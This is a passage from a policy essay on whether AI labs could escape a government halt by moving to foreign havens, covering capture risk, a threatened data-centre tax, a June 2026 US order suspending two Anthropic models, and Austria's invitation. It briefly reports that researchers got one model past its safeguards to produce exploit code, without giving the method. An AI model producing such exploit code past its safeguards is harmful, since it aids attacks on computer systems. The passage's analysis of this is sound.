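The most far-reaching objection was that if an AI system is powerful enough to change the balance between states, the country it sits in can seize it, if necessary by sending soldiers for the servers. A company that already has such a system is therefore too late to move, and a company that doesn't have one yet can't use it to win protection from a host. This removes much of Woodruff's exception, because the lab that is far enough ahead to leave everything behind is also the one its home government has most reason to seize first. The objection assumes that the government notices in time, which it might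 not if the lab keeps its results secret. It also applies to the haven, since the host could seize the system of a team that escapes early and succeeds there.

Barriers at home change the calculation more than capture does, because the project meets them first. Let *p* be the chance that the project gets out, and suppose that a failed attempt is worth −20, for frozen accounts and prosecutions. Under a strict halt, where staying is worth nothing, a project heading for a perfectly safe haven should try if

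60*p* − 20 × (1 − *p*) > 0

which means that *p* has to be above 25 percent. If the haven has a 30 percent chance of capturing the project, reaching it is worth 37.5 instead of 60, and *p* has to be above 35 percent. If Woodruff is right, the largest American labs have a much smaller chance than either, so they would stay even if every haven were safe. The risk of capture matters more for projects whose home states have less power to stop them.

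### Trump's threatened tax

A company could prepare for a halt by building its data centers abroad years in advance. On November 20, 2026, President Donald Trump said that American companies could build data centers in other countries but would pay "a tremendous tax", arguing that China would otherwise "take all of them". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also said the administration would not let a planned data center in Finland go ahead, which sounds more like a ban than a tax.

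Trump's remarks have no legal force on their own. He said officials hadn't heard the plan before, and he gave no rate, date or list of companies. Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026) adds that he named no legal authority for the tax, and that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta already run data centers overseas.

A tax may be harder for the president to impose than a ban. Congress normally sets taxes, and a court had recently ruled against tariffs that Trump imposed without Congress. In the Redwood Research essay, Woodruff distinguishes that ruling from the power to block a company's departure, because tariffs are taxes and a block is an absolute restriction. By the same reasoning, the president could probably stop a lab from shipping its chips to Finland more easily than tax it for shipping them.

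A tax or ban that took effect would keep more American computing within reach of a halt order and leave fewer foreign governments with an American data center to seize. But announcing it in advance gives companies a reason to build abroad before it starts.

### The order of June 2026

The order that came closest to a halt began with a disagreement about safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

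After the government learned of their report, it sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company let foreign nationals use the models without a licence, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to.

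Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments." It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent legal process. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the exploit code in the Amazon report. The company has an interest in that finding, but government testers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong.

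The legal basis was open to challenge. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department had said that using software remotely isn't an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought the department lacked it. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

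The government began to relax the order after two weeks. On June 26, a second letter allowed listed trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. The controls ended on June 30, and both models were available again on July 1.

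Besides restricting Anthropic, the government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concluded that, until Congress acts, American developers have to expect that the government can suspend their main products with little warning. If that expectation lasts, all of them will have less reason to stay in the United States.

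### Austria's invitation

Europe first asked for access. Three days after the order, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Austria went further. Alexander Pröll, its state secretary for digitalization, proposed exploring "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union" in a letter to Virkkunen that Reuters reported on June 28. He offered the company legal certainty, market access, capital and values that suited it.

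Pröll didn't explain how this would work and admitted that people would doubt it could. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) says the plan could have meant a European subsidiary, an arrangement to store data in Europe, a shareholding or something looser. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* interprets it as an invitation for Anthropic to move its headquarters. The article treats the idea as unrealistic, partly because the Trump administration would probably retaliate and partly because The Decoder considers Anthropic deeply patriotic.

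The offer left out nearly everything that matters to a project worried about capture. "Legal certainty" might have meant a binding promise not to take the company over, or just a stable set of rules. "Capital" might have come from private investors or from governments that wanted a say in return. The published parts of the letter don't mention who would hold the weights, where the chips would come from, or what European authorities could demand in an emergency. Pröll also had no power to commit the EU or the other member states to any of it.

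Accepting the offer wouldn't have let Anthropic avoid the order either, because any export of the two models required a licence. Anthropic would have needed the US government's permission to send the weights to Vienna. Without it, the company could have moved its headquarters, but its best models would have stayed behind.

Two days after Reuters reported the letter, the US government lifted the controls. Anthropic hadn't immediately commented on the proposal, and Virkkunen's office hadn't publicly answered it by June 29. On July 14 the company appeared before a European Parliament committee. White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* describes a tense hearing about Europe's dependence on American models. Anthropic's representative, Donny Greenberg, said the company would keep working with the US government and welcomed cooperation with EU bodies. No move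 was announced.

Anthropic had so many reasons to stay that it would have done so even if the chance of capture in Austria had been zero. It expected to resolve the dispute quickly, and did. It could still sell its other models, so staying was worth a great deal. It depended on American chips, customers and investors, and Washington could probably have stopped it from leaving. The company never said that fear of capture in Europe kept it from leaving, and its decision to stay doesn't show that.

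The order may matter more for its effect on possible hosts. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that coercion encourages countries that depend on American AI to end that dependence, and that repeated coercion speeds this up. They compare this with satellite navigation, where Europe built Galileo because the United States, though an ally, could deny access to GPS in a crisis. Each further order like the one in June could give more governments a reason to want a frontier lab on their own soil. A fleeing project would then have more offers, but from hosts that want to control the technology themselves.

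### Deterring flight by making havens dangerous

A home state could deliberately raise the chance of capture. It could announce that it won't help a project that flees, end its investment treaty with a likely haven, or tell host governments that it wouldn't object to a seizure. Each step would weaken a protection that might otherwise restrain the host.

If the home state raised the risk of capture, fewer projects would flee, but hosts would capture a larger share of those that did. Suppose that six projects flee over some period when the chance of capture is 20 percent, so hosts capture 1.2 of them on average. If the home state raises the chance to 60 percent and only three projects flee, hosts capture 1.8 on average. Because the risk has tripled, the number of projects that flee would have to fall by more than two thirds for captures to fall.

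Whether the home state should accept this depends on why it ordered the halt. If it thinks anyone who continues the work endangers the world, three flights are better than six, whoever ends up in charge of the projects. If it mainly fears that a rival government will get the model, the policy has made things worse. A captured project could also be harder to stop than an independent one, because it would have a state's money and police behind it. But the host government has trade, alliances and chip supplies to lose, so the home state may have more leverage over it than over a few hundred exiles.

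A high risk of capture is likely to deter teams that value their independence, but not teams that welcome state control. A host would find the willing teams the easiest to put to work. The home state may therefore lose fewer projects, but those it loses may do more for the foreign government.

Barriers at home avoid this problem because a project stopped at the border stays within the home state's reach. The home state could also reward a host for shutting down a refugee project. That would make the haven dangerous for the project without encouraging the host to run the model, but the host could still secretly copy the weights before collecting the reward.

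The home state can also deter flight by making staying more attractive. In the first example, raising the value of staying from 0 to 20 lowers the threshold from 80 percent to 53 percent, so a 60 percent risk of capture would now deter the project. No foreign government gains from this. The home state could set an end date for the order, offer a quick appeal, pay compensation or let the company keep selling older models. Compensation costs money, and the other concessions make the halt less strict, which a government that believes the danger is serious may not accept.
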